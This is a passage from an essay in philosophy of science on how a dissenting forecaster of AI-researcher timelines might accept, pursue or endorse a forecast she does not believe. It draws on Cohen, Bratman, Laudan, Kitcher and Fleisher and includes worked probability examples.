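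The dissenter also differs from the people in Elgin's examples of productive disagreement. One is a materialist who welcomes the work of dualists, who think the mind is not wholly physical, but strongly doubts that they are right and expects them to see their error eventually. The materialist accepts what she already believes. At 51%, the dissenter would be accepting a claim that she thinks is slightly more likely to be false than true. Elgin's definition permits this, as the case of the frogs shows, but in her argument she says less about how well inquiry goes when people accept claims they don't believe.

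*Conciliationism and Fictionalism* moves even further from belief by suggesting that people treat disputed commitments as fictions justified by their usefulness. Two people can use different fictions without conflict, much as two cities can use different map projections. This would spare the dissenter any awkwardness with her peers, but it could also leave them with no need to answer her, because she and they would only be saying that they find different assumptions convenient, not that anyone made a mistake.

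### Accepting a probability

Jack accepts a claim that is either true or false, whereas the dissenter's original view was a 15% probability. Lennertz describes three ways to understand accepting a probability. A person might fully accept a claim about a probability. They might partially accept an ordinary claim, where partial acceptance relates to full acceptance as credence relates to belief. Or they might accept a probabilistic content that isn't a claim in the usual sense. Lennertz's theory is compatible with all three.

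The theory is mainly about people whose credences are vague. Someone whose confidence in rain is anywhere from 10% to 80% may have to settle on a figure before deciding what to do, and Lennertz thinks she does so by accepting one. Accepting a figure outside her range, such as 1%, would usually be irrational, but there are exceptions. Suppose you think the chance that your keys are in your office is at most 5%, and your partner won't help you search unless you accept that it is 25%. If you need the help, it is reasonable to accept 25% for the purposes of the search. The dissenter would be accepting 15% while her credence was 51%, so she needs an exceptional reason too, and keeping a neglected analysis in use might be one.

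She can do this in several ways. The bluntest is to accept that *no such AI will arrive before 2029* and reason from there. She would have to explain why the acceleration that METR reported at Anthropic didn't lead to automated researchers, and she could work out which signs of a slowdown should appear first. This premise is more extreme than her own analysis, which left a 15% chance that such an AI would arrive before 2029. It also prevents her from asking how likely that arrival is, because under the premise the probability is always zero.

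Another option is to accept 15% as an input to a model. Suppose the model estimates the chance that TED-AI, which beats top experts at virtually everything, arrives before 2030. She puts this at 60% if AI can replace the best researchers before 2029 and 5% if it can't. (These figures are only for illustration.) With her own impression as the input, the model gives

0.15 × 0.60 + 0.85 × 0.05 ≈ 0.13

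With her actual credence it gives

0.51 × 0.60 + 0.49 × 0.05 ≈ 0.33

She can report the 13% as the model's result under her assumption and still think the chance is 33%. Cresto's *Belief and contextual acceptance* develops a formal account in which people rationally shift their probabilities within a context, and this would be a simple case. But changing only one input can be misleading. If she got 15% by assuming that shortages of computing power slow AI research, the same shortages would probably slow the step to TED-AI, so she should change the 60% too.

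It may therefore be better for her to accept the causal claim behind her forecast. Suppose the claim is that AI research depends so heavily on computing power for experiments that adding automated researchers speeds it up very little. She gives this claim a credence of 40%. If it is true, she thinks the chance of the AI arriving before 2029 is 15%. If it is false, she thinks the chance is 75%. Her overall credence is then

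0.40 × 0.15 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.06 + 0.45 = 0.51

At work she takes the claim as a premise, and 15% is the right forecast given that premise. When she steps back from the work, she remembers that the claim is probably false, and her credence is 51%. She doesn't have to pretend to hold either figure, and she can change one without changing the other.

This version also shows how her research could change her mind. If the claim is true, a company that gets better AI assistance but no extra computing power should speed up very little. Suppose she finds such a company and it did speed up very little. If that result is twice as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, her credence in the claim rises from 40% to 57%. Her credence in the AI's arrival falls from 51% to 41%, provided the result has no other bearing on the date. Her colleagues can check the same result without having accepted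 anything.

She is doing more than supposing the claim to be true, and Bratman distinguishes acceptance from mere supposition. She spends months collecting data on computing budgets and looks for collaborators with access to more data, which nobody does for a passing "what if". Alston would probably call the claim her working hypothesis, because he thinks that accepting something means regarding it as true, which may be difficult when her credence is only 40%. Either label suits her purposes, as long as nobody takes it as a sign of her credence.

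Her credences still affect what it makes sense for her to accept. Engel (1998) argues in *Believing, Holding True, and Accepting* that Cohen and Bratman make acceptance look too independent of belief. Bratman's house-builder accepts the highest prices partly because she thinks there is a real chance she will have to pay them. Similarly, the dissenter has some reason to work from a causal claim she thinks is 40% likely. If she thought it only 1% likely, she would need a much better reason to keep working from it.

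### Whether acceptance stays separate from belief

Alston thinks acceptance can turn into belief. Someone who joins a church and accepts its doctrines without feeling sure of them may come to believe them as she becomes more involved. That might be welcome in a church, but it would be a problem for the dissenter. If a year of reasoning from her old analysis moved her credence from 51% back towards 15%, she would be less accurate for no good reason.

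Experiments have found something similar, including among lawyers, the standard example of people who can accept what they don't believe. In *The automatic influence of advocacy on lawyers and novices*, Melnikoff and Strohminger (2020) report ten experiments with 3,104 participants in which an incentive to argue for one side changed people's beliefs about character, guilt and punishment. This happened even when participants could gain money by holding true beliefs, and among professional lawyers, whose training is supposed to protect them against it.

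The effect can appear quickly. Spamann (2020), in *Extension*, randomly assigned law students to represent one side of a legal argument in class. Within 40 minutes their predictions clearly favoured their own side, and reminding them that a prediction calls for a more neutral point of view didn't help. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied international debating competitions, where experienced debaters are also assigned sides at random. The debaters' factual beliefs moved towards the side they had to argue, though less than in laboratory studies. Neither an hour of hearing arguments from both sides nor a tenfold increase in the reward for accuracy removed the effect.

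The students and debaters were assigned their sides at random, so being on a side was no evidence that it was right. But these studies are about arguing for a position, and the dissenter might do most of her work without arguing with anyone. They also cover much less time than a research project. Even so, she would be unwise to assume that her credence will keep matching the evidence just because she has decided to keep it separate from the forecast she accepts.

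She could check for drift by writing down her credence at the start of the project, along with what she would expect to find if the bottleneck claim were true and if it were false. Suppose that after a year her credence has fallen from 51% to 40%, though her findings are about equally likely whether the claim is true or false and nothing else relevant has happened. Then her credence has probably fallen because she has been working from the premise, not because of the evidence. A colleague who hasn't been using her premise could estimate how far the same findings should have moved her.

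Engel reports that Cohen explains self-deception in similar terms, saying that a self-deceiver believes one thing and accepts the opposite, perhaps because the truth is unpleasant. The dissenter likewise believes one figure and accepts another. Keeping a record of both would make it harder for her to forget which one she believes.

### Bets, savings and decisions

Someone who accepts a forecast for research shouldn't use it to place bets. Suppose a ticket that pays $100 if no such AI arrives before 2029 costs $80. In the morning, the dissenter reasons from the 15% forecast she has accepted, values the ticket at $85 and buys it. In the afternoon, she reasons from her credence of 51%, values it at $49 and sells it for $55. She loses $25 whether or not the AI arrives. Lennertz thinks that switching like this is irrational because it defeats the purpose of accepting something, which is to have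 a settled basis for deciding what to do. The dissenter can avoid the loss by using her credence for every bet, as the house-builder does.

Acceptance does have a place in her private life, but for different reasons. In an example Engel takes from Kant, a doctor has to treat a patient in danger without knowing the disease. The doctor settles on a diagnosis and acts on it while admitting that another doctor might do better. Engel explains that the doctor does this because it is safer to err on the side of prudence. When deciding how much to save, the dissenter might likewise accept that human researchers will still have jobs in 2029, since saving too little could be worse than saving too much. In the same week she might advise a laboratory to accept that human researchers will have been replaced by then and to get its safeguards ready. The two premises contradict each other, but each could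 be sensible where she uses it, and neither has anything to do with the benefit of her dissent to other forecasters.

The case is harder when a research project turns into advice. Suppose an agency asks the dissenter whether to prepare now for the arrival of such an AI. Preparing costs 10 units and would prevent a loss of 50 units if the AI arrives before 2029, so the agency should prepare if the chance of arrival before then is above 20%. At 15%, the expected loss from not preparing is 7.5 units, so waiting looks better. At 51%, it is 25.5 units, and the agency should clearly prepare. If she answers from her research premise, she will give advice that she has reason to think is bad.

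Stalnaker's remark about harmless falsehoods suggests that she can keep using the premise in a decision if replacing it with her credence wouldn't significantly affect the answer. If preparing cost only 5 units, 15% and 51% would both favour it, so it wouldn't matter much which she used. It would matter if she had flatly accepted that no such AI will arrive, because any preparation would then be a waste. In Elgin's example of a jury, jurors who disagree may all be rational, but a hung jury is a bad outcome because the court needs a verdict, whereas palaeontologists can go on disagreeing about the Neanderthals for decades.

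Some decisions that look like part of the research are also practical. Suppose the dissenter is considering a three-year study of how human research teams use AI, which would be worthless if AI replaced those teams before 2029. If she assumes that no such AI will arrive by then, she rules out that risk. But if her credence that it will arrive is 51%, she should expect the study to be slightly more likely than not to be wasted. She can use the assumption to design the study, but if she also used it to decide whether to begin, she would be assuming away the main reason not to.

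## When an unlikely forecast is worth working on

The dissenter settles how she will reason at work by accepting the bottleneck claim. She still has to decide whether a claim she thinks is only 40% likely to be true is worth a year of her time, which she could instead spend improving her colleagues' model or doing something other than forecasting.

Larry Laudan, a philosopher of science, argued in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) that scientists ask separately whether to treat a theory as true (the context of acceptance) and whether to keep working on it (the context of pursuit). Nyrup's *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning* (2017) gives the example of John Dalton's atomic theory, which many nineteenth-century chemists worked on but were reluctant to accept. Jöns Jacob Berzelius worked extensively on atomic weights and set out all the theory's difficulties to find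 out whether it deserved acceptance.

Laudan used "acceptance" to mean something closer to judging a theory worthy of belief, as Cabrera points out in *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit*. Cohen used it to mean a policy of using a claim as a premise. The dissenter who builds her research on a claim she thinks is 40% likely accepts it in Cohen's sense, but in Laudan's terms she is pursuing it without accepting it.

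Laudan judged whether to accept a research tradition (a family of theories with shared assumptions and methods) by how effectively it had solved problems so far, and whether to pursue it by how fast it was solving them. Suppose models based on recent trends explain 12 of 15 well-known facts about AI progress, but have explained only one new fact this year. A new model of bottlenecks explains just 4 of the 15, all of them since January. Laudan would call the trend models more acceptable and the bottleneck model more worth pursuing.

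His criterion is unfair to ideas that few people work on. Duerr and Fischer (2025) mention general relativity in *Rationally warranted promise*. The theory produced a burst of results after 1915 but stagnated from about 1925 to 1955, partly because most physicists were busy with other things. If rapid progress were necessary, the theory wouldn't have been worth pursuing in those years, yet it revived successfully in the later 1950s. A lone dissenter has the same problem. If eight forecasters solve four problems a year and she solves one, her approach is progressing at a quarter of the speed overall but twice as fast per person, which would be a fairer measure.

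### The economy of research

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who died in 1914, had suggested a standard that depends less on past progress. He thought scientists should choose between ideas the way people with limited budgets do, because ideas are plentiful and testing them takes time and money. He called this the economy of research. The physicist Steven Weinberg, whom Nyrup quotes, received about fifty preprints a week and couldn't have evaluated them all fairly even if he had done nothing else.

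By Peirce's standard, an idea's improbability can be a reason to test it early. If a quick test would show that the idea is false, scientists can rule it out and move on. Peirce compared this to twenty questions, in which a good question narrows the possibilities whatever the answer is.

Nyrup turns the economy of research into a decision-theoretic model. In the simplest version, a researcher starts out undecided about a claim and ends up believing it, rejecting it or remaining undecided. The value of pursuing the claim depends on how likely it is to be true, how likely the work is to lead to each verdict if the claim is true and if it is false, and how much each outcome is worth.

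Suppose the right verdict on the bottleneck claim is worth 1 to the dissenter, the wrong one −1, and no verdict 0. If the claim is true, she has a 30% chance of establishing it and a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it. If it is false, she has an 80% chance of finding this out and a 10% chance of wrongly believing it. At her credence of 40%, the expected value of the work is

0.40 × (0.30 − 0.10) + 0.60 × (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.08 + 0.42 = 0.50

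If her credence were 20%, the value would rise to 0.04 + 0.56 = 0.60. The work is worth more when the claim is less likely because, with these figures, she is better at refuting a false claim than at establishing a true one. This holds only while she is undecided, because she gains nothing by rejecting a claim she has already rejected. Nyrup concludes that a claim worth pursuing generally needs some chance of being false as well as some chance of being true.

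The simple model leaves out the time and money that research takes, because they are hard to weigh against knowledge, but they can decide whether a forecast is worth working on. In the late 1980s physicists tested a proposed "fifth force", about 1% as strong as gravity and with a range of around 100 metres. By the end of 1990 they regarded it as refuted, but some continued the experiments because their apparatus was already running. With little extra time or money, they could look for other departures from Newton's law and improve their techniques. Similarly, a dissenter who has spent months collecting data on computing budgets might have good reason to finish analysing the data even after losing most of her confidence in the bottleneck claim.

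Duerr and Fischer also weigh costs against benefits, but they doubt that anyone can usually quantify them. In their "virtue-economic account", the benefits are the virtues an idea would probably have if it worked out, such as accuracy, explanatory power and the ability to connect facts that seemed unrelated. The costs are the mental effort of developing the idea, which is smaller if the idea is simple, fits with established knowledge or suggests next steps. A competent and impartial judge decides how much weight each virtue deserves. To keep the weights from being arbitrary, the judge checks them against celebrated successes, such as Bohr's model of the atom, and against broader views about how science works, adjusting each until they fit together. Judges who follow this process can still rank ideas differently.

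The bottleneck claim does fairly well by these standards. It could explain why some AI companies speed up more than others, and it suggests what to measure next. But much of the relevant data is confidential, and Duerr and Fischer set aside material costs, such as the cost of obtaining it. Their demand for impartiality is also hard for the dissenter to meet, because she would be judging her own analysis. If a colleague whose forecast is 60% thinks the dissenter's project deserves funding, that is better evidence of its promise than her own enthusiasm.

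### Thirty years without continental drift

Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had slowly moved apart. According to Šešelja's *Scientific Disagreements* (2026), the main problem with the theory was that nobody knew what could move them. Alexander du Toit, one of Kitcher's useful dissenters, produced more evidence for the theory in the early 1920s. Later in the decade, Arthur Holmes proposed that slow currents of rock beneath the crust carried the continents along.

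A geologist in 1929 could reasonably have thought continental drift improbable. But it might explain many different geological facts at once, and its few supporters were making progress on its most serious problem. Šešelja and Erik Weber concluded in a 2012 study that the theory was worth pursuing on the arguments available at the time. A number of North American earth scientists considered pursuing it futile, and some ridiculed it.

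Research on drift largely stopped for about 30 years, until the theory returned in the 1960s as plate tectonics. It is hard to say how much sooner geologists would have reached the truth if they had kept working on it. The evidence that eventually persuaded them came largely from the magnetism of the ocean floor, which nobody had surveyed in the 1920s. More work on drift might have led to those surveys earlier, or only to decades of argument about Holmes's currents. Geologists also remember the episode because Wegener turned out to be right about the continents, but the case for pursuing drift in the 1920s would have been just as good if the continents had never moved.

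### Disagreeing about what to study

The dispute that ended the neglect of continental drift was partly about priorities. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews, and independently Lawrence Morley, used the idea that new ocean floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards. The new rock takes on the direction of the Earth's magnetic field, which reverses from time to time, so the floor on either side of a ridge should have stripes of alternating magnetism.

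Researchers at the Lamont Geological Laboratory in New York objected that some samples from near the Mid-Atlantic Ridge were too old to fit the theory of sea-floor spreading. Harry Hess, who had originated the theory, decided that somebody must have mislabelled or misdated some of them. Such suspicion was justified in at least one case, because researchers who had dated a ridge sample at about 30 million years later corrected the figure to 3 million.

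Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, thinks both sides could have agreed that the old samples were a serious problem. They differed over whether a model had to account for them immediately or could do so later. Lichtenstein argues that many disputes that seem to be about which theory has been most successful so far are more directly about which one to pursue. Hess was right to set the awkward samples aside, but people defending a hopeless theory would probably also have said that their awkward evidence could wait.

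Cabrera finds a similar confusion in arguments about string theory, which is meant to unify the fundamental forces of physics but can't yet be tested directly. When physicists say they "trust" the theory, they may mean that they believe it or only that it deserves more work. Similarly, a forecaster who says that long timelines "deserve to be taken seriously" may be giving them a high probability or only asking people to study them.

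The dissenter's original forecast of 15% and her colleagues' 60% are different answers to the same question, and they would still differ if everyone agreed on what to study next. But her colleagues could reject her forecast and still think somebody should do her research.

### Dividing the work without disagreeing

That possibility matters because philosophers have sometimes assumed that a community will pursue several theories only if its members disagree. Thomas Kuhn worried that if all rational scientists followed the same rule for choosing theories, they would all choose the same theory at the same time, and nobody would develop the alternatives.

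Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer, in *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, reply that Kuhn overlooked the possibility that scientists could agree that several theories are worth pursuing and then each work on a different one. A geologist in the 1920s could have thought that her profession should pay attention to continental drift while she went on studying volcanoes. Likewise, all five forecasters could settle on 51%, agree that someone should investigate bottlenecks, and give the job to whoever has the best data.

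Whether a project is worth pursuing also depends on the goals it serves. Šešelja and colleagues call a project epistemically worth pursuing if it serves goals such as explanation and understanding, and practically worth pursuing if it also serves ethical, social or political ones. An excellent history of computing bottlenecks, for example, would be epistemically valuable but of limited practical use to a government that has to make plans before 2029.

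The philosopher Michael Strevens has a way of measuring how much one more person would add to an approach. If s(n) is the approach's chance of success with n workers, the marginal contribution of the next worker is

m(n) = s(n + 1) − s(n)

With the two success functions from Kitcher's example, 0.6(1 − e^(−0.1n)) and 0.3(1 − e^(−0.1n)), this gives the same figures as before. A twentieth worker on the favoured approach adds about 0.009 to the chance of success, and a first worker on the other adds about 0.029. The neglected approach is half as promising, but its first worker adds more than three times as much.

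The same sum shows how unpromising an approach can be and still deserve its first worker. If 19 people are already on the favoured approach, a newcomer adds more by starting the other one as long as its chance of success with unlimited workers is above

0.6 × e^(−1.9) ≈ 0.09

or 9%. If only four people are on the favoured approach, the threshold is about 40%. Other dissenters matter too. With 19 people on the favoured approach and 12 on the other, it makes almost no difference which one the next person joins.

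Before the dissenter applies this to timelines, she has to count the people working on each approach across the whole field, not just in her group of five, because economists elsewhere may have been measuring the same bottlenecks for years. Nobody knows the true success functions for forecasting, so she can expect at most a rough comparison. The 0.3 is also different from the probability of her forecast, because a study can succeed by showing that computing power isn't a bottleneck, which counts against her.

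### What a lone truth-seeker would do

Kitcher's claim that a lone truth-seeker should work only on the theory she believes depends on the idea that working on a false theory tends to produce more falsehoods. Nyrup disagrees for two reasons. First, a reliable test of a false theory will probably show that it is false, and that result is a truth. Second, a well-established theory may have little left to teach, while an untested one may offer many chances of discovery. Nyrup allows that Kitcher's worry is more plausible when someone uses a poorly supported theory's methods to solve some further problem. If the dissenter fed her 15% into a model of later events and believed the results, one probable error would lead to others.

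The Brier score can show how much a lone forecaster would gain from testing the bottleneck claim. A decisive test would move the dissenter from 51% to either 15% or 75%, so her expected gain, the average squared change in her forecast, is

0.40 × 0.36² + 0.60 × 0.24² ≈ 0.086

The test would reduce her expected penalty from 0.250 to about 0.16, even if she didn't believe the claim and had no colleagues who would benefit. So she doesn't have to be an altruist to study a claim that she thinks is probably false. But if she could learn more by studying something else, she may need some concern for her group to choose this claim.

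### Whether anything goes

Allowing people to work on theories they don't believe can seem to allow them to work on anything. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend raised a version of this objection against Imre Lakatos, who had called research programmes "degenerating" when they stopped making successful new predictions. Feyerabend pointed out that a degenerating programme might always be about to recover. Lakatos at times conceded that a scientist could rationally stay with such a programme as long as she admitted its poor record.

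Nyrup answers with an example from Philip Quinn. A hunter can go after rabbits or tigers, but she has only a 50% chance of killing what she shoots at, and a wounded tiger is very dangerous. Admitting the risk doesn't make it sensible to hunt tigers. Similarly, the dissenter can admit that her programme is doing badly and still be foolish to continue it.

Cabrera rejects a stricter rule, which would be to pursue only claims with a credence above some threshold, perhaps 10% or 20%. Scientists usefully work with models they know to be false, such as one that treats the ocean as infinitely deep, and with pairs of theories that can't both be true. The rule would also ignore how much work a claim takes to pursue. It might be worth spending an afternoon on a claim with a 5% chance of being true, but not ten years on one with a 30% chance.

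It seems better to be permissive about what people may investigate but more demanding about what deserves their limited time. Suppose somebody predicts the arrival of AGI from numerical patterns in an ancient text. Nobody else is working on this approach, but the first person to join would still add almost nothing, because no result would be evidence about AI. The dissenter has to say what she could find out, how she would recognise it and why it would be worth the effort. Her colleagues can criticise her answers and her beliefs without trying to stop her work or control what she believes.

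### What to work on before 2029

A forecast on its own gives a researcher little to do. The dissenter can work on the causal claims behind it, beginning with how much AI research depends on computing power. One simple model makes the speed of research proportional to

L^a × C^(1−a)

where L is the amount of research labour, C is computing power for experiments and a is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose automated researchers multiply labour by ten while computing power stays the same. If a is 0.7, research becomes about five times faster. If a is 0.3, it becomes only twice as fast. Two forecasters who disagree about the date may really disagree about a, and they can try to estimate it from periods when companies' staff and computing power grew at different rates. The formula never lets labour run into an absolute limit, so a dissenter who expects one would need a different model.

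She could also study the speed-up itself. Most public estimates combine staff reports with evidence that has several plausible explanations, including the extra computing power that Tadepalli mentioned. A more informative study would randomly assign similar research projects to teams with the newest AI models and teams with older ones. If every team had the same computing budget, any difference in how long they took would be much easier to attribute to AI. Only AI companies could run this study on their own frontier research, but an outside evaluator could help design it and check the results.

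The best tests are those on which the two sides predict different results. Higher benchmark scores usually don't distinguish between them, since people with long timelines may expect higher scores too. Duerr and Fischer describe the search for the Higgs boson as an especially good investment, because physicists expected to learn a great deal whether the Large Hadron Collider found the particle or ruled it out. For forecasters, comparing companies with different amounts of computing power might be nearly as informative, if both sides wrote down their predictions beforehand.

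The dissenter can make progress long before anyone knows whether the AI will arrive on time. In Laudan's terms, she might solve a problem by explaining why one company sped up more than another, or by predicting next quarter's speed-up better than the trend models do. If she finds that a colleague's model counts the same improvement twice, correcting it is progress even if his forecast hardly changes. A fall in the group's average forecast isn't progress in itself, because her colleagues may simply be tired of arguing with her.

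### When to stop

Suppose three independent tests all go against the bottleneck claim, each with a result that is twice as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. Her credence in the claim would fall from 40% to about 8%, and her credence that the AI will arrive before 2029 would rise from 51% to about 70%. The expected gain from a further decisive test would then be only 0.026, less than a third of the gain at the start. The test might still be worth a week, particularly if she already had the data, but another year would be much harder to justify.

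She should also be suspicious of the claim if she has to revise it after every failure. She might first say that computing power will limit research once AI doubles the amount of labour, then once AI multiplies it by five, then by twenty. Each revision could be reasonable, but if none of them leads to a successful new prediction, her programme is degenerating in Lakatos's sense, and she would do better to work on something else.

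A single bad result may not justify stopping. Šešelja describes how researchers largely abandoned the idea that bacteria cause peptic ulcers after a large 1954 study seemed to refute it. The study used a method that people already had reason to doubt, and in the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren discovered *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium that does cause ulcers. Before giving up, the dissenter should find out whether the test would have detected a bottleneck if there had been one.

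Success can also give her a reason to change topics. If her early results attract a dozen capable people, another study of bottlenecks may add less than a study of a neglected question, such as how long it would take to get from SAR to TED-AI. She could switch to that question even if she were more confident in the bottleneck claim than ever.

Geologists could take 30 years to study continental drift because the continents would still be there, but work on a dated AGI forecast has to finish in time to be useful. A project that finishes in 2030 can't improve anyone's forecast of whether the AI will arrive before 2029, and one that finishes in late 2028 would be too late for most of the decisions that depend on the forecast. As the date gets closer, the dissenter has more reason to choose small tests that finish in months, even if a larger study would eventually teach her more.

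## Endorsement as committed advocacy without belief

Besides testing the bottleneck claim, the dissenter could help her group by defending the "long timeline", the claim that the AI won't arrive before 2029. Someone may need to argue for it, answer objections and keep going when new evidence looks bad. She gives it a 49% chance of being true, so she can't do this as a believer. Accepting it as a premise isn't enough either, because people can reason from a premise in private without ever defending it. The attitude Fleisher calls endorsement in *Rational Endorsement* would suit her better. He thinks that benefit to the group can justify endorsing a claim, but not believing it.

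### Ellie and the sunset moth

Fleisher begins with an entomologist called Ellie, who studies the Madagascan sunset moth. Most of her colleagues think the moth's brilliant colours warn predators that it is toxic. A newer hypothesis is that the moths use colour and polarised light to signal to one another. Nobody has done behavioural studies of this signalling yet, and Ellie thinks the warning theory is more likely to be true. But few entomologists are working on the signalling theory, so she takes it up. She defends it in print and in discussion, sometimes says outright that it is true, and stays committed to it although most of her colleagues disagree. Away from work, she admits that she doesn't believe it.

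Fleisher thinks Ellie is behaving as an excellent researcher should. On his account, someone who endorses a claim within a field of research

1. is disposed to assert it or express commitment to it in some other way;
2. takes herself to have an obligation to defend it;
3. uses it as a premise in further reasoning;
4. shapes her research programme partly around it;
5. has a resilient commitment to it, which can survive strong contrary evidence;
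6. regards it as a live option, meaning that she doesn't know it to be false;
7. aims to promote successful inquiry by endorsing it.

In *A Defense of Endorsement*, Fleisher softens the list by saying that endorsers typically meet these conditions. He also describes endorsement as a kind of acceptance, but one that has more requirements than Cohen's. An engineer who designs a bridge with Newton's mechanics accepts the theory for that purpose, but she has no duty to defend it and isn't hoping it will turn out to be true.

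The dissenter could endorse the long timeline itself. Fleisher also lets people endorse a claim *about* a theory, such as that it is the best model available, so the dissenter could instead endorse her model of computing bottlenecks and present 15% as the forecast it implies.

### Reasons that aren't evidence

An intrinsic epistemic reason for a claim is a reason to think it true. Evidence is one example, and consistency is another, because no inconsistent theory can be true. An extrinsic epistemic reason concerns how well inquiry goes and is not evidence that the claim is true. Fleisher's example, borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Steel, is testability. Researchers learn more by working on theories they can test, but many testable theories are false, so testability is hardly a sign of truth.

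The shortage of people defending a theory can also be an extrinsic reason to endorse it. Fleisher remarks that, as evidence, this shortage is a reason to doubt the theory. He thinks beliefs and credences should respond only to intrinsic reasons, while endorsement should respond to both kinds. He therefore agrees with Christensen that the dissenter's usefulness does not support a credence of 15%.

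Some philosophers would say that extrinsic reasons are just practical reasons with an intellectual goal. To illustrate the worry, Fleisher supposes that endorsing a theory would mean working in a laboratory near a good sandwich shop. Hungry people think less well, so endorsing the theory would improve the researcher's work. But the sandwiches hardly seem to be an epistemic reason to endorse it.

He replies that a reason has to promote an activity's goal in a way that meets the activity's own standards. In chess, you have a chess reason to castle if castling would improve your position. If moving your rook would reveal a tattoo that frightens your opponent into playing badly, that would also help you win, but it isn't a chess reason, because frightening people isn't part of the game. Similarly, scientists recognise the division of labour, but not the distance to lunch, as a proper consideration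 in choosing a theory.

The reply fits the clear cases, but it is hard to say where legitimate reasons end and illegitimate ones begin. Fleisher counts a researcher's excitement about a theory as a legitimate reason because people work harder on what they like, but sandwiches help in much the same way. He also thinks the atheist scientist from the bribery cases could rationally endorse theism for the sake of the research her grant would fund, though a funder's preference seems more like a nearby sandwich shop than like a theory's testability. He leaves open whether a field's standards come from convention. If they do, pleasing funders would be an epistemic reason in a field where everyone chose theories to please funders.

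None of this affects the dissenter much. Her reasons are that few people defend her view, that she can test the model behind it, and that she already has some of the data. Forecasters would presumably accept all three as proper. Even if someone called them practical reasons, she could still act on them, and they would have no bearing on her credence.

### Working out what to endorse

To weigh the two kinds of reason, Fleisher uses decision theory. The value of endorsing a claim is

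EV(A) = Σ P(S | A) · u(A and S)

where A is the act of endorsing it, S is a possible state of the world, P(S | A) is the probability of that state if she endorses the claim, and u is the utility of endorsing it in that state. She should endorse whichever claim has the highest expected value.

The formula is the ordinary one for any decision. Fleisher makes it epistemic by putting five constraints on the utilities:

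- **Truth.** Endorsing a claim is worth at least as much if it is true as if it is false.
- **Information.** A more specific claim is worth at least as much as a vaguer one.
- **Consistency.** Endorsing a contradiction is never worth more than endorsing anything else.
- **Marginal contribution.** Endorsing a claim is worth more when one's own work adds more to the project's chance of success.
- **Inertia.** Endorsing a claim becomes worth much more once one has already endorsed it.

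The truth constraint is deliberately weak, since it allows endorsing a false claim to be worth more than endorsing a true one. The information constraint seems too strong as he writes it, because it would make endorsing "no such AI before 2029, and then one in March 2034" at least as good as endorsing "no such AI before 2029", even if the AI arrived in 2040. The constraint would be more plausible if it compared the two claims only when both are true or both are false.

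For the dissenter, suppose that one more person working on the neglected long timeline would add 3 percentage points to that project's chance of success, while one more on the crowded short timeline would add 1. These figures are illustrative, but Kitcher's model gave similar ones for 20 people. Suppose also that each point is worth 5 units if the claim she endorses is true, and 1 unit if it is false, since defending a false claim can still expose other people's mistakes. Leaving inertia out for now, her utilities are:

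| | AI arrives before 2029 (51%) | It doesn't (49%) |
|---|---|---|
| Endorse the long timeline | 3 | 15 |
| Endorse the short timeline | 5 | 1 |

Her choice of what to endorse doesn't affect when the AI arrives, so the expected values are

long: 0.51 × 3 + 0.49 × 15 = 1.53 + 7.35 = 8.88

short: 0.51 × 5 + 0.49 × 1 = 2.55 + 0.49 = 3.04

She should endorse the long timeline because it has too few defenders, even though she thinks the short one is slightly more likely to be true. If another person would add 1 point to either project, the long timeline would be worth only 2.96 and the short one would be worth slightly more.

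The result doesn't depend much on the value she puts on defending a false claim. With the figures in the table, the long timeline is the better choice if she thinks it is more than 12.5% likely. If defending a false claim were worth nothing, she would need to think it more than 25% likely, which she does.

Harm to other people could reverse the result. If she expected her advocacy to persuade people to delay preparing for an AI that then arrived, she might replace the 3 in the table with −20. Endorsing the long timeline would then be worth −2.85. Fleisher's constraints don't mention such harms, but he says moral reasons can override the case for endorsing a theory.

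Kitcher briefly considered treating concern for the community as part of a scientist's own rationality, but dismissed the idea as redefinition. Fleisher thinks he was wrong to dismiss it. Kitcher and Strevens rely on scientists' desire for prestige to spread them across different theories, and Fleisher replies that someone who wants only to help find the truth should be able to make the same choice rationally. That seems right, though the result follows partly from building marginal contribution into the utilities. A forecaster who cared only about endorsing true claims would endorse the short timeline, and the formula doesn't show that she would be making a mistake.

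### How long she should hold out

Fleisher includes inertia because he thinks inquiry would suffer if researchers dropped expensive projects at the first strong evidence against them. Such evidence sometimes turns out to be misleading. But a large enough rise in utility can justify staying with a project however strong the evidence against it. Suppose that once the dissenter has endorsed the long timeline, its two utilities double to 6 and 30. Endorsing it is now worth at least 6, while endorsing the short timeline is worth at most 5. She would do better to keep endorsing the long timeline even if she thought it had no chance of being true.

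A committed advocate should still lower her credence in a claim when the evidence goes against it, and her duty to defend the claim gives her a reason to answer objections, so she wouldn't be ignoring the evidence in the usual sense. But no evidence could change which side she argued for, whatever her reason for choosing it. She would have to keep defending the claim even if she had picked it on a whim, or if it had since become so popular that she could do more good elsewhere.

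It would be better to count what the dissenter would actually lose by switching. In *How to Endorse Conciliationism*, Fleisher lists the losses from changing research programmes among the extrinsic reasons for staying with a theory, so his account may not need a separate constraint. If abandoning her project would waste work worth 1 unit, the dissenter should keep endorsing the long timeline until her credence in it falls to about 6%, rather than 12.5%. As she finished the work, she would have less to waste and would need less evidence to switch.

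With Fleisher's stronger inertia, she might not have to stop endorsing the long timeline until it was no longer a live option. That could take a very long time, because people can be nearly certain that a claim is false without knowing that it is. Someone with one ticket in a lottery of a million arguably doesn't know that it will lose. Fleisher uses the live-option condition to exclude claims such as the denial of human-caused climate change, which he says we know to be false, but it doesn't exclude a forecast that is only very improbable.

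A dated forecast at least has an end point. The long timeline would be refuted if a leading company replaced its human researchers with AI in mid-2028 and outside evaluators confirmed it, and the short one would be refuted if nothing of the kind had happened by the start of 2029. If the evidence fell between these cases, a committed advocate could always say that the company was exaggerating or that "replace" meant something stricter. The dissenter would therefore be wise to write down, before she starts, how low her credence can fall before she stops defending her forecast.

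### Whether an endorser lacks a spine

The philosopher Elizabeth Jackson objects that endorsement is spineless. In Fleisher's illustration, he tells a conference that a certain theory of justification is correct. When asked over drinks afterwards whether he believes it, he says he is only about 40% confident. Jackson thinks people should be prepared to stand by their deepest commitments everywhere, and that it can be rational to *believe* some controversial claims.

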